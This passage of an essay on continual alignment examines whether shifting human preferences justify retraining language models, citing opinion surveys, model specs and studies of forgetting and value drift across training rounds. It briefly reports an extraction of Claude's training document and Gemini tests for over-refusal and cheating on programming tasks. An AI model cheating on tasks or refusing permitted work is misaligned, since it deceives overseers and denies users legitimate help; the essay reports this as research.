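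They then tested the other explanations. The rise was just as large among returning voters (1.90 points a month), so a change in who voted cannot account for it, although the site recognises voters only by their network address. Newcomers who arrived later were harsher on their first vote than those who arrived earlier. The voting page's code changed 56 times, but the share still rose by 1.03 points a month between changes. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and for conversation length, only lowered the estimate to 1.57.

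A change in the facts is harder to rule out. A fixed model has no information about events after its training, so its answers about current affairs get worse with time. The published votes do not include the text of the prompts, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could not check directly how much this contributed. They also could not tell whether voters had raised their standards or had become better at spotting flaws.

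The consequences for RLHF depend on whether developers collect comparisons or ratings of acceptability. When voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024. Voters became harder to please without, on average, changing which model they preferred. A higher standard need not change the gap between two scores, so it would have little effect on a reward model trained on comparisons. A developer who asks raters whether each answer is acceptable would see lower ratings, and could mistake them for a decline in the model. The stable average may also hide changes that cancel out. If voters had come to prefer shorter answers, for example, this would help the stronger model in some pairs and the weaker one in others.

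### Opinion surveys over decades

There are no comparisons of chatbot answers from the 1990s, so the evidence for change over decades comes from opinion surveys. In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, 11% supported same-sex marriage in 1988. Support was 45 points higher by 2014, which HeraldNet's *Most Americans support same-sex marriage* describes as among the fastest changes the survey has measured. In Gallup polls, support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in 2026, as Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*.

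Views on abortion changed much less over an even longer period. The table combines figures from Gallup (2026), a Biblical Recorder report on the 2025 poll, and Gallup's analysis of its 2026 poll.

| Abortion should be | 1975 | May 2003 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal under any circumstances | 21% | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| Legal only under certain circumstances | 54% | 57% | 55% | 47% |
| Illegal in all circumstances | 22% | 19% | 13% | 17% |

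The middle position was the most common in all four years. The eight-point drop in 2026 may overstate any change in opinion, because the same figure was 50% in 2024 and polls of about 1,000 people often differ by several points by chance. Gallup does identify one lasting shift. In May 2022, just after the leak of a draft ruling that would end the constitutional right to abortion, 53% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances, a majority for the first time. The figure was still 48% in 2026, higher than was typical before 2022.

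In January 2026, however, the Pew Research Center found that 60% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. Pew's question offers "legal in most cases" and "illegal in most cases", whereas Gallup's separates "most circumstances" from "only in a few". Pew also surveys its panel online, while Gallup surveys by telephone. The two polls were four months apart, and the gap between them is as large as the rise since 1975 in the share who want abortion to be legal under any circumstances. Comparing Gallup's figure for one year with Pew's for another could therefore suggest a false trend or hide a real one.

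Surveys like these usually interview new people each time, so a population's average can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views become adults. How fast the average changes can help show whether this is the cause. Suppose 2% of adults are replaced each year, which is more than the actual rate in the United States. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every new adult supported it, support would rise by only four points in two years. The AP-NORC Center's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights* reports an eight-point rise between 2012 and 2014. Sampling error could account for some of that, but many people probably did change their minds.

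Replacement may still explain much of the longer rise. If new adults were 40 points more supportive than the people they replaced, replacement would add 0.8 points a year, or about 21 of the 45 points gained between 1988 and 2014. Gallup reported in 2023 that older adults, Protestants and Southerners had all gone from majority opposition to majority support since 1996. The shift among older adults doesn't prove that individuals changed, because the older adults in the two polls are mostly different people. A 65-year-old in 2023 was 38 in 1996.

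Younger Americans are more supportive of same-sex marriage, so generational replacement should have kept pushing support up. If the recent fall is real, some people must have turned against same-sex marriage. But the six-point drop is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce, since the 2026 poll has a margin of error of four points and the earlier polls probably have a similar one. Most of the drop occurred among Republicans, but people change parties, so the Republicans of 2026 are not quite the same group as those of 2022.

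Stable overall support does not show that individuals' views are stable either. According to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*, overall support for same-sex marriage stayed between 68% and 71% from 2021 to 2025, while Democrats' support reached a record 88% and the parties moved apart. The same could be true of abortion. Only surveys that interview the same people repeatedly can show whether individuals' views have changed.

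Whether people changed their minds or younger generations replaced older ones also affects how a developer could detect the change. An assistant that tracks each user's preferences would detect no change if every user kept the same views for life, even if the population's average moved by 20 points. New comparisons from a fresh, representative sample would reveal the change in both cases. But a developer that keeps the same annotators for years will see only the part that comes from people changing their minds.

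## The argument from changing preferences to repeated training

The argument for continual alignment needs four premises:

1. A model should fit people's present preferences.
2. Those preferences change.
3. A frozen model, one whose parameters stay as they are, does not follow the change.
4. Nothing short of retraining makes it follow.

Together, the premises imply that developers must keep training models as long as human preferences keep changing. But each premise holds for only some of these changes.

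In one hypothetical case, a medical body lowers the age at which it recommends a screening test from 50 to 45 because new studies have found the disease in younger people. In another, jokes about foreign accents go out of favour. When a user wants a joke for a colleague's retirement party, the share of judges who prefer one about the colleague's accent to a milder one falls from 70% to 40%.

### Which preferences a model should fit

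It isn't obvious that the latest preferences should take priority over earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should align with the earlier preference, the later one or neither. This question is hard even when the model had no part in the change, and changes that the model caused raise further problems.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is a standard example. Suppose that a user who does not want children asks an assistant whether to have them. A model that fits the user's present preferences will lean towards no, although the same person might be glad of the child later. Tomašev and colleagues conclude from Paul's work that an assistant that anchors people to their current values may keep them from the experiences through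 which values change. This is a reason not to hold people to old preferences, but it is also a reason not to treat their present ones as final. The premise that a model should fit present preferences is much more plausible once the user has become a parent and changed, because there is little reason to serve values the user no longer holds.

Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person whose values change should consider how much their past, present and future selves each value an option, and add up the results with weights:

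U(option) = w_past · u_past(option) + w_present · u_present(option) + w_future · u_future(option)

Take a user who once wanted gentle comments on drafts and now wants blunt ones. The scores are invented.

| | Past self | Present self | Expected future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle comments | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Blunt comments | 2 | 7 | 6 |

With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the past, present and future selves, gentle comments win by 6.2 to 5.2, even though the present and future selves both prefer blunt ones. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, blunt comments win by 6.2 to 5.4. The premise that a model should fit present preferences amounts to giving the present self all the weight. Tomašev and colleagues observe that an assistant that learns only from a user's history gives all the weight to past selves. Developers who pool old and new comparisons give some weight to both past and present,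 but without deliberately choosing how much. If they have ten old comparisons for every new one, the past gets about 91% of the weight.

The case for following an earlier preference over a later one is strongest when the person meant the earlier one to be binding. Someone who has given up gambling may ask an assistant to refuse any future request for help with a bet, and a model that always followed the latest preference would break that arrangement. But the assistant can keep such a request as a note about one user, so it gives a developer no reason to train everyone's model on old judgments. The case for following old preferences is even weaker when a whole population changes. Many of the people who enjoyed accent jokes have changed their minds or died, and they never asked anyone to preserve their taste.

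Another objection is that a model should follow the norms of the role it fills rather than people's preferences, just as a good doctor follows professional norms no matter what the patient would like to hear. OpenAI has moved some way towards this in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 revision includes following relevant social and professional norms. But norms change too, and the decline of accent jokes is as much a change of norm as of preference. The argument therefore still works if "norms" replaces "preferences" in the four premises. The replacement does make some changes easier to detect, because professional bodies publish their new norms with dates.

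On another view, the target is what people would want after careful thought and with the relevant information. The turn against accent jokes may then leave the target unchanged, because the people who liked them might always have objected if they had considered how the colleague would feel. A model that fitted these considered values from the start would need fewer updates. But nobody can observe considered values, so developers have to estimate them from what people say now, and they need to update the model when their estimate improves, just as they do when preferences change.

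Guessing at people's considered values is also risky. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". As a compromise, OpenAI says the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but should leave the decision to the user.

Safety limits are the clearest exception to the premise. If most annotators came to favour helping people build biological weapons, developers should not go along with them. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude has hard constraints, including a ban on such help. OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither users nor other companies building on its models can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. According to OpenAI's *Inside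 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the hard rules mostly prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority among instructions.

Old preferences can also protect people in cases such rules don't cover. Tomašev and colleagues, whose simulations mostly favour models that adapt, acknowledge that keeping a model strongly tied to earlier values could help when a society turns against human rights. Their mathematical model cannot distinguish a harmful change from a useful one.

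Developers still have to decide what counts as a limit, and they revise those decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI added a hard rule about supporting users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that could isolate them or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Mowshowitz reports that a year later OpenAI changed its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions so that users can override it. But OpenAI made both changes by a published decision, which is quite different from training on annotators' current preferences. The premise is therefore most plausible for defaults, such as whether to joke about accents when the user has expressed no view.

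### How much preferences change during a model's life

Preferences often change slowly compared with how long a model is in use. Even the rise in US support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2014 averaged only 1.7 percentage points a year. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and plans to retire the model from ordinary chat on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. At that rate, opinion would shift by 0.8 of a percentage point over the model's five and a half months in ordinary chat.

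A shift of that size would usually have little effect on the trained policy. If the share of judges who prefer an answer falls from 70% to 68%, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. The policy is more sensitive near an even split, where a fall from 51% to 49% lowers the answer's probability from 60% to 40%. But about half of the judges would prefer the other answer in either case.

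Some models last longer than this. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, it left the model available to companies that use it in their own software, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Still, the comparisons may well be used for longer than the models, and replacing a model doesn't help if its successor is trained on the same ones. In one set of surveys, support for same-sex marriage rose by four points a year between 2012 and 2014. At that pace, the fall from 70% to 40% in the joke example would take seven and a half years. Few chatbots will be in use for that long, but a developer that reuses its comparisons for each new model could end up with data that old.

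Change can also be sudden. Tomašev and colleagues simulate both slow drift and occasional shocks, which they set to be much larger than the drift. They suggest that technological breakthroughs or ecological crises could cause such shocks. After a shock like the COVID-19 pandemic, even a model a few months old might be out of date. The speed of change therefore matters too, because a developer who replaces models often and collects fresh comparisons can ignore most slow drift but not a shock.

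The screening guideline changes in a single day, but people's preferences probably don't change with it. Before and after the change, they want advice based on the best current evidence.

### What a frozen model can follow

Training sets the rule π(y | x) that a model uses to turn a prompt x into an answer y. Freezing the model fixes this rule, but users can still change the prompt. If a new guideline lowers the recommended age for a test from 50 to 45, a user can include the guideline in the prompt, and the model can then recommend the test at 45 without any change to its parameters.

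Developers already build products on this principle. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. The index can be updated without retraining the model.

This works only if the model learned to favour answers based on current evidence rather than the answer 50 itself. If every comparison about screening favoured "start at 50", a reward model could learn to score that answer highly whatever else the prompt contained. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways elsewhere. A developer can test for this by putting an invented guideline with a starting age of 43 in the prompt and checking whether the advice changes.

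A frozen model can even follow some changes in values. Screening involves a trade-off between finding the disease early and alarming healthy people, and the medical body might lower the screening age without any new study, because it now cares less about false alarms. A model that has learned to follow current guidelines can still give the new advice, because the content of a guideline is one more fact for it to use, whatever led the doctors to change it.

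The same may be true of jokes. A model that has learned to avoid jokes that hurt their audience can adapt if it is simply told that most people now find jokes about accents hurtful. That information may not be enough for a model that has learned from thousands of comparisons that accent jokes score well. Whether a frozen model can follow a change therefore depends partly on how general its trained values are. Developers seem to want more general ones. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI states that it aims for models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

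Training a model on a general value has a limit, because that value may change too. If people stopped minding whether jokes were hurtful, the model could not infer the new preference from facts about which jokes hurt. Someone would have to tell it that hurtfulness no longer mattered, and it would have to follow that instruction over its training.

OpenAI's tests give a rough indication of how far frozen models fall behind revised rules. OpenAI scores successive models on scenarios drawn from its Model Spec, and newer models comply better. It attributes this mainly to real improvement, but also to a small effect of measuring older models against more recent policies. But this effect reflects revisions to OpenAI's own rules, which may change faster or slower than what users want.

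### Changing the instructions or remembering the user

The cheapest alternative to retraining is to change the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's message. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default and better at adapting its tone. Such a change can reach every user at once and is easy to reverse. In the joke example, a developer could add "Avoid jokes about people's accents unless the user asks for them."

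OpenAI has chosen training for other changes. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to detect signs of distress more accurately. One likely reason is that signs of distress are varied and subtle, which makes them harder than tone to describe in a few sentences. Some changes in taste may also be hard to describe. People often recognise that a joke has dated without being able to give a rule for it, and comparisons between responses can capture judgments that nobody has put into words.

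An instruction also has to contain the new preference. Son and colleagues found that giving only a date in the prompt is not enough, so someone must first notice that preferences have changed and work out how. And an instruction can change only what training has left adjustable. In OpenAI's scheme, hints in the conversation can override defaults about tone and style, but only explicit instructions can override defaults about truthfulness and objectivity. Neither is supposed to override a hard rule. If OpenAI decided to relax a hard rule, a system prompt should not be enough, because a model that let prompts override its hard rules would be unsafe.

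Memory and personalisation can adapt a model to individual users. ChatGPT's settings let users choose a base style and adjust characteristics such as warmth and the use of emoji. The October 2026 Model Spec has a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. For humour, this is better than retraining in one respect, because the model can treat people with different tastes differently. If 40% of people still like accent jokes, any single default will disappoint a large group. OpenAI gives a similar example: a user who asks for a roast should generally get one despite the default against abusive language.

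Memory of a user's preferences does not help someone who uses the model for the first time. A default is the model's best guess when it has no information about the user's preference, so memory cannot supply it. Notes about users also go out of date. A two-year-old note that a user enjoys a certain kind of joke recreates the problem of outdated preferences on a small scale, although deleting a note is much easier than undoing training. Mowshowitz describes guidance in the new Spec against overgeneralising from a user's history or letting it override the details of a request. This would limit the damage from old notes, if models follow it.

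### Written rules and their revisions

Developers can also state the target in a document and revise the document when the target changes. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents but have little independent guidance on how to write them. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

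| Date | Document | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Anthropic's constitution | First version |
| 2024 | Model Spec | First version |
| 12 September 2025 | Model Spec | New top level for rules that no one can override; principles for models that act in the world; changes based on public input |
| 27 October 2025 | Model Spec | Guidance on delusions and mania; rule on users' ties to the real world |
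| 18 December 2025 | Model Spec | Principles for users under 18 |
| 21 January 2026 | Anthropic's constitution | New document that explains the reasons behind the intended behaviour |
| 18 August 2026 | Model Spec | Guidance on teenagers, false premises and the model's limits; removal of advice for older models |
| 29 October 2026 | Model Spec | New structure around five values; removal of most style rules |

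OpenAI thus published five revisions in under 14 months. This is good evidence that rules change, but much weaker evidence that preferences do. OpenAI says it usually revises the Spec because of public feedback, problems found internally, changes in its policies, and new capabilities and products. It also says the Spec has evolved as the company has learned more about users' preferences, but a developer can learn more about preferences that have stayed the same. Anthropic replaced its first constitution partly because Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). That would have been a fault in the old rules even if nobody's values had changed.

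The central parts of the Spec have been fairly stable. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice, with the same basic order of authority. Style rules changed most, as the argument from changing preferences would predict. But the boundary between style and values is disputed. OpenAI described the removed material as style guidance, while Mowshowitz objects that it included a section on loving humanity, which is more than a matter of style.

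Revising a document is usually not a real alternative to retraining, because most revisions don't take full effect when the developer publishes them. OpenAI explains that training may lag behind updates to the Spec, which it usually writes for about zero to three months ahead. After the October 2026 revision, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and that the company was testing new training methods to teach the values.

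Anthropic's constitution also works mainly through training. Anthropic describes it as a crucial part of the training process in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), and Azar reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic data and rank answers. An accidental discovery confirmed this. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of a document about its values that was not in the system prompt. Anthropic then confirmed that it had used the document in training.

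In principle, a developer could put the whole text into every prompt. Willison puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models process. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens of input for GPT-6.1 Terra and 5 cents per million for text it has already processed and stored. At those prices, including 35,000 tokens in every prompt would cost about $35,000 per million requests, or $1,750 if the text was stored. Some developers could afford that, and a revision would then reach the model the same day. But the model would still need to follow the new text where it conflicted with its training.

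For most purposes, written rules don't remove the need to train, but they do remove much of the need for new human comparisons. Suppose a developer revises its rules to discourage jokes about accents. A language model can rank old and new answers by how well they fit the revised rules, and the developer can train on these rankings without asking annotators to compare jokes. The developer can also relabel its entire stock of prompts, which avoids pooling contradictory judgments. This is repeated alignment training, but it isn't RLHF in the sense of fitting a model to people's comparisons.

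Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution and discussion of it will spread through the data used to train later models. Anthropic can publish a new version, but it can't remove the old one from everything people have written about it. A later model might therefore learn some of the old rules before its alignment training begins.

A document also contains the developer's view of what people want, which may be wrong or out of date. Public consultation helps correct that view. OpenAI based some of its September 2025 changes on a public input process, and with the October 2026 revision it asked people where they disagreed. Consultation matters more if one document governs many users. In an extension of their simulation, Tomašev and colleagues found that values set by a developer drew different groups towards a single standard, even when the groups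 had little influence on one another.

### The conclusion that survives

The argument fails for the screening guideline. People still want current advice, and a frozen model that can look up the guideline should be able to give it. If tests show that the model still recommends screening at 50 when given the new guideline, the developer should have a reason to retrain because the earlier training taught too narrow a lesson, not because preferences changed.

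The argument is stronger for accent jokes. The default should follow present taste, which has changed, and a model trained on the old comparisons will probably keep favouring the old jokes. Even so, the developer should try an instruction before retraining the model. Retraining becomes necessary if the model does not follow the instruction reliably or if nobody can put the new taste into words. It may also be necessary for models that other people download and run with their own prompts.

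The argument still supports a duty to keep asking people what they want and a conditional duty to retrain. Developers can convey a new preference to a model through prompts, memories or written rules, but they still have to find out when the default is out of date. They should retrain when new human judgments show a lasting change in opinion, the default ought to follow opinion, and methods short of retraining fail to produce the new behaviour. Slow drift alone would seldom make this urgent. Even at 1.7 points a year, the average rate of change in opinion on same-sex marriage, a 70% majority takes about 12 years to shrink to an even split. A sudden change in opinion could make retraining necessary much sooner.

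## What a later round of training does to an earlier one

A new round of training can fail by removing preferences that people still hold, by leaving in place preferences they have given up, or by doing both. Suppose a developer retrains a model on new comparisons in which judges prefer milder jokes to jokes about accents. Afterwards the model might write worse apology emails to professors, although people's idea of a good apology hasn't changed, and it might also keep making jokes about accents.

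The formula for the optimal policy helps explain this. If the training data contain no preference between the possible answers to a prompt, the optimal policy for that prompt is the one the model already had, so an ideal update would forget nothing. Real training, however, adjusts parameters shared by all prompts, and the DPO loss covers only the prompts in the new data, so it doesn't penalise changes in the answers to other prompts. The reference policy therefore limits change in the jokes, which the developer wants to change, but does nothing to preserve the emails the developer wants to keep as they are.

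### Losing preferences that people still hold

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model forgets by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another. They took two objectives from each of four datasets and ran both orders. They used LoRA, a common method that saves resources by leaving the model's own parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones, in this case about 1% as many. The second round used none of the first round's data, and its reference policy was the model produced by the first round.

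Their main measure is a margin, which they calculate for pairs of stored answers that the model did not see in training:

margin = β · ( log[π(preferred | x) / π(rejected | x)] − log[π_base(preferred | x) / π_base(rejected | x)] )

Here π_base is the model before either round, so margins after both rounds are measured against the same model. A margin of zero means training has not changed how strongly the model favours the preferred answer. With the paper's β of 0.3, if the preferred answer is twice as probable as the rejected one under the base model and eight times as probable under the trained model, the margin is 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42.

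They also report accuracy, the share of pairs with a margin above zero. The base model scores 50% by definition. A pair can count as accurate even if the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, as long as the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows what happened to whichever objective was trained first.

| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Margin on first objective, before and after second round | Accuracy on first objective, before and after |
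|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
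| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

HH-RLHF is the set of comparisons that Anthropic published from the work of Bai and colleagues. On this dataset, helpfulness training in the second round cut the harmlessness margin by 23.6%, and harmlessness training in the second round cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%. The margin is logarithmic, so the 68.8% cut reduced the average gain in the odds of the helpful answer (a geometric mean) from a factor of about 11 after the first round to about 2 after the second. The forgetting was partial, since both objectives stayed above the base model's level.

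Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted from the start. One round of harmlessness training lowered accuracy on helpfulness from the base model's 50% to 38.1%. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, training on either objective alone raised accuracy on the other to about 85%, and the second round improved both. How much a model forgets seems to depend heavily on how much the new objective has in common with the old one.

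On PKU-SafeRLHF, later helpfulness training did not weaken what the model had learned from the harmlessness comparisons, which often set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer and so give a very strong signal. When harmlessness training came second, the average helpfulness margin doubled but accuracy fell by 10 points. This can happen when a few pairs gain a lot. If three pairs have margins of 1 each, and later training changes them to 5, −0.5 and −0.5, the average rises to 1.33 although two of the three are now worse than in the base model. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence and conclude that harmlessness training damaged helpfulness here.

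Averages can also hide losses when some pairs improve and others get worse. For each pair, Bhandari and colleagues also compared the two answers' average log-probability per token, without reference to the base model. Helpfulness training on HH-RLHF barely changed the harmlessness average on this measure, because gains on 47.5% of the pairs offset losses on most of the others. When harmlessness training came second, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved. The quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident lost the most, and the least confident quarter lost nothing on average. In UltraFeedback, the most confident quarter gained the most.

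*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) measures changes in a model's knowledge by counting separately the questions it got right before training but wrong afterward, and those it got wrong before but right afterward. The overall score can stay stable even when many answers change in each direction, and a newly learned answer doesn't help someone who relied on a forgotten one.

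Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients for the old and new objectives during the second round and found that they were nearly orthogonal. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for the forgetting, that the two objectives push the parameters in opposite directions. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase a loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Across the eight runs, the average cosine was between −0.007 and 0.028. The second round's change to the added parameters was also at almost a right angle to the first round's change.

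This is good evidence against a head-on conflict, but it doesn't mean that the second round leaves the old objective alone. For one small step,

change in old loss ≈ −(step size) · (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are the two gradients. If they are orthogonal, the right-hand side is zero. The approximation ignores curvature, though, and the effects of curvature can accumulate over the roughly 280 steps of an HH-RLHF round. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), which builds a training method on this idea, accordingly describes its constraint as a first-order one.

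Near-zero cosines are also unsurprising in a space of 84 million trainable parameters, where unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. And each gradient is an average over a batch, so pairs that the new training helps can cancel out pairs that it harms. Most tellingly, the cosines were as close to zero in UltraFeedback, where the old margins roughly doubled, as in HH-RLHF, where the margins fell, so evidently they can't be used to tell forgetting from improvement. Bhandari and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and think more indirect causes are likelier, such as a difference in the strength of the two signals or the absence of the old data, which many remedies for forgetting partly restore.

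None of the preferences the model forgot were outdated. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs for which one objective reversed another's label, and less than 1% of the prompts in HH-RLHF overlapped.

### Keeping preferences that people have given up

Research on the opinions that models express shows the opposite failure more clearly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these opinions through the training of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

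They describe each change with two numbers:

drift magnitude = average probability of a stance at the end of a stage − its average probability at the start

drift time = training steps until the probability comes close to its highest or lowest value / all steps in the stage

Supervised fine-tuning had a large and rapid effect. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, made it more supportive of immigration instead. Neither dataset is meant to teach opinions, but 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Many of the neutral WildChat examples are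 refusals to answer.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued with preference training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and found that it usually changed the stances little. They tried DPO, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and SimPO (a simplified relative of DPO with no reference policy). After training on UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion had moved by more than 0.13, but SimPO had raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

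One possible reason is that the comparisons contain little disagreement about values. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one condition they labelled the supporting answers as preferred, and in the other they reversed the labels. The table shows how much each condition changed the probability of the preferred stance in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained on WildChat.

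| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Action on climate change | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Action on climate change | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

So preference training, at least with DPO, can change a model's values when the comparisons are about values. On abortion, almost all of the new opposition replaced neutral answers, so DPO mostly gave the model an opinion rather than reversing one. Climate change is a better example of a reversal, because support fell by 0.40 as opposition rose.

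The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and SimPO's to a loss that stops widening the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set amount. But they used the recommended settings for each algorithm, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of the other two. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so it may explain part of DPO's larger effect. PPO also had much larger effects on models first trained on Alpaca, raising opposition to immigration by 0.37. However, the published magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models in that condition are identical in every cell, which is probably a copying error.

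A much larger test also suggests that supervised fine-tuning is important. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), the interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash using only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. These versions behaved much like the finished products in tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns against extending the result to other companies' models and leaves open whether later stages could have changed these properties if the developers had wanted them to.

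In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to replacing an outdated preference. They used 200 survey questions whose most common answer differs between US Democrats and Republicans. They made eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by supervised fine-tuning on different mixtures of these answers. The versions ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. They then trained each version again on every mixture to find the one that would bring it back to an even split.

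A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all eleven versions to an even split when the new data was roughly balanced. After DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to where they had started, and the most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, never reached an even split with any mixture of data.

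The optimal-policy formula predicts the DPO result, because balanced comparisons give a reward gap of zero and leave the reference policy's old opinion intact. Supervised fine-tuning has no reference policy, and its optimum depends only on the new examples. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of several answers that the current model writes, so if all of them take the same side, it has no opposing answer to compare them with.

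Even after later training reverses a model's preference, the model may be unusually easy to turn back to the old one. Liu and colleagues took models that had been through three rounds of training and trained them further on answers opposed to their current leaning. This changed 83% or 62% of the answers, depending on the direction, when the later rounds had reversed the original preference, but only 25% or 28% when the preference had stayed the same throughout. These were multiple-choice answers to political questions, so the percentages may not carry over to open conversation.

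### Whether the two findings conflict

Bhandari and colleagues found that a round of DPO could remove most of what an earlier round had taught. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO, on some of the same data and with similar models, hardly altered the values a model expressed. Both can be true, partly because the first study measured margins, which depend on the probabilities of stored answers that the model might never write, and the second measured stances in the answers it does write. The helpfulness margin could therefore fall by two-thirds without changing how often the model supports immigration.

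The content of the comparisons probably matters more. HH-RLHF contrasts helpful answers with unhelpful ones and safe answers with unsafe ones, but it rarely contrasts answers that support immigration with answers that oppose it. When Bhatia and colleagues supplied comparisons between opposing stances, DPO changed stances a great deal.

This doesn't explain everything, because the harmlessness comparisons shared almost no prompts with the helpfulness comparisons and still reduced helpfulness. Perhaps they taught a general trait, such as caution, that affects answers to nearly all prompts, whereas an opinion on immigration affects far fewer. If so, a developer who trains a model to avoid accent jokes should check whether it has also become worse at other jokes.

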